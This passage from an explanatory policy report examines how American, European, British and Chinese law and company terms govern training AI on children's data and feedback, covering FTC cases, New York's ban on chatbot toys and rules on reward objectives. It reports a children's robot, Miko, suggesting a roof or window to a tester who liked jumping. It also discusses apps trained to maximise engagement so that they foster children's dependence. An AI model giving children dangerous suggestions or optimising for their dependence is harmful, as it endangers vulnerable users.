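Amazon's case is the closest to training on a child's thumbs-down. The company kept recordings of children talking to Alexa, its voice assistant, partly to improve its speech recognition. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. When parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it failed to remove all the transcripts. An FTC official said that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

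Yet the FTC's announcement of the Alexa order doesn't mention any requirement to delete the models Amazon had already improved. The order bars Amazon from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve any product. Amazon therefore seems to have kept the benefit of past training, while two much smaller services, Kurbo and Edmodo, had to give it up. Three cases are too few to establish a policy, and the breaches differed. Kurbo and Edmodo collected data without permission, while the main charge against Amazon was that it kept data too long. But a company deciding whether to mix children's ratings into an expensive general model can't be sure which treatment it would get.

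### Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of six. When an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is under 16, though countries may lower that age to as low as 13. France chose 15 and Germany kept 16. Britain, which kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, chose 13.

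Under the regulation, a company may instead rely on its "legitimate interests", unless the user's interests or rights outweigh them, particularly when the user is a child. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, depending on the circumstances. A company could try to justify all three uses of the thumbs-down this way without asking any parent. For each use, it would have to show that it needed the data, that less intrusive data wouldn't do, and that its interests outweighed the child's. The girl could also object. If the company's justification failed, regulators could order it to erase the model, according to the Board.

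The GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble states that such decisions should not concern children. Choosing which hint to show a pupil is too minor to count, but an app that moved her to a lower maths set based on her ratings might fall under the restriction.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, issued the Children's Code for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The code has applied in full since September 2021. Regulators and courts must take it into account, although it is not a statute. It makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and entitles an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old to equal protection, though it expects companies to explain things differently to them.

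The British code says profiling should be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason to leave it on. Companies should collect only the data they need for the parts of a service that the child is actively and knowingly using, and should let her choose separately which parts to switch on. A tutoring company could argue that adapting to the child is an essential part of tutoring. It would be much harder to argue that a child who complains about a hint is knowingly helping to train next year's model. The code thus separates adaptation from training more clearly than COPPA does, and offers the choice to the child.

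European law also treats feedback from a button press differently from feedback read from a child's face. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools and other educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that sold European schools a robot like the preschool tutor, which took its reward from children's expressions, would probably break this ban even if every parent agreed. The ban doesn't cover toys used at home.

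### What companies promise

Where the law leaves a company free to choose, its own terms determine how it can use children's feedback. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT. Users can turn off training on their conversations, and in September 2025 the company introduced controls that let parents do this for their teenagers. But OpenAI has also warned on its help pages that if a user rates a reply, it may train on the whole conversation even when training is off. Someone who has opted out could therefore share a private conversation with the company for training by giving one answer a bad rating.

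When Google opened its Gemini chatbot in 2025 to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage, it said it would not train on the children's data. For older teenagers, it left the setting that stores conversations and allows training off by default. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on European adults' public posts and on people's questions to its chatbot, but not on public data from the accounts of Europeans under 18. That exclusion covers what teenagers post publicly, not what they ask the chatbot.

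Toy makers often buy their AI from another company. Mattel, which makes Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own website warns against children under 13 using ChatGPT, and those children are most of Mattel's customers. A parent would need to read both companies' terms to find out what happens to a complaint a child makes to a doll.

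### Bans on talking toys

New York has decided that a parent's consent isn't enough for some toys. On 24 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children of 12 and under (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) forbids companies to make, distribute or sell them in the state. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that a toy hurt anyone. The ban takes effect in late February 2027, 90 days after it became law, so shops could still sell the toys for Christmas.

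The ban applies to toys that contain an "AI companion". Under the definition New York enacted in 2025, this is a system that simulates a human-like relationship by remembering a user's preferences and past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The ban would not cover a toy dog that learns tricks from a button. It apparently would not cover a talking bear that stored nothing from its conversations either, even if its maker had programmed it to keep children talking for as long as possible.

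Learning from children was only a small part of the case for the ban. Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, argued that the toys encourage emotional dependence, record family conversations and say dangerous things. When a tester said they liked jumping from high places, a children's robot called Miko suggested a tree, a roof or a window and reminded them to be safe.

The bill's original version would also have required state agencies to report within four years on the toys' benefits and risks, including whether companies use the data to train AI. The amended text has no such requirement, although Gounardes's June statement still described a task force that would study the toys during the ban. Without the study, legislators could reach the end of the ban in 2032 with little more evidence than they have now. The ban may make evidence harder to collect, because researchers in the state can't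 simply buy the toys and follow the families who use them.

California has considered a wider ban, a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots for anyone under 18. The Canadian Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* reported in mid-2026 that the state's Senate had unanimously passed the bill, SB 867. Two other bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, would regulate companion chatbots in all kinds of products, and each had passed one chamber. Since January 2026, California law has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

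Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that members of Congress have introduced a bill on AI toys and that a Maryland bill to regulate them died. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. None of these measures would affect the tutoring app unless it also behaved like a friend.

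### Permission and purpose

COPPA requires a company to disclose how it intends to use children's data, but not what it trains its model to increase. Suppose two tutoring companies send parents the same form, asking permission to use children's ratings "to personalise lessons and improve our service". One rewards its model for raising scores from one quiz to the next, and the other for minutes of use. COPPA treats both forms the same, because "improve" can describe either plan.

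The legal complaint against Kurbo, an app meant to get children as young as eight to lose weight, was that it collected their data without their parents' permission. Many people would object first to the app's aim, but COPPA would have done little to restrict that aim if the app had obtained valid parental consent.

Consent can even distort what a system learns. Suppose that half of 1,000 pupils prefer hints and half prefer answers, and that parents agree to training for 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. The company would then train on 100 pupils who prefer hints and 300 who prefer answers, although the class is evenly split. (The figures are invented, but parents who read privacy notices closely could easily differ from other parents in how they bring up their children.)

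In 2024 the FTC proposed barring companies from using the internal-operations exception to encourage or prompt children to use a service. Supporters wanted to stop companies from exploiting children's immaturity to keep them online. Most commenters opposed the proposal. They argued that it was vague, that it would cover homework reminders as well as manipulative notifications, and that it might violate the First Amendment. The FTC agreed that the wording was too broad and dropped the proposal, but said it might still sue companies whose methods of prolonging use put children at greater risk of harm.

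The proposal would only have removed an exemption from the requirement to get parents' consent. Even if the FTC had adopted it, a company with that consent could still have trained its app to maximise minutes of use. Regulating an objective is also difficult because a reminder to practise Spanish and one to return to a game can use the same data and software, so a rule has to distinguish them by what they do for the child.

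Britain's Children's Code comes closer. Under the Code, companies should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, and it discourages features designed to keep them online. But a company can reply that nobody has shown its app to be harmful, which will often be true if nobody has tested for harm. The Code's duty to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration is broader, and a regulator could use it to question why an app rewards time spent using it rather than learning.

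The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion isn't the system's objective, so engineers can't defend a system by saying they only wanted higher ratings. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible teenagers could well be banned. A tablet that gradually taught a six-year-old to prefer videos to building probably wouldn't be, because the harm is too slight or too hard to prove.

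China's regulators have addressed the design goals of AI systems most directly. Chinese law treats the personal data of children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it, so this rule covers the 11-year-old but not the 15-year-old, as in America. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, companies would need separate consent to train on users' conversations, and a guardian's consent to offer emotional companionship to minors. They also could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or causing addiction.

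A company can easily evade a ban on design goals if regulators look only at what it writes down. If it rewards long conversations, it can truthfully report that dependence was never its goal, even when dependence is the result. New York's law on chatbots for minors, which Hochul signed in October 2026, instead prohibits features that foster emotional dependency in children. While it was still a bill, business groups complained that its definition of a chatbot was too broad and would in effect shut minors out of useful tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

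An inspector enforcing either kind of rule against a system that learns would need to know what the company rewards the system for, as well as what the product does. For the tutoring app, the inspector would need the reward formula, the weight on each part, and results from pupils tested without the app. COPPA does not require a privacy notice to include any of these.
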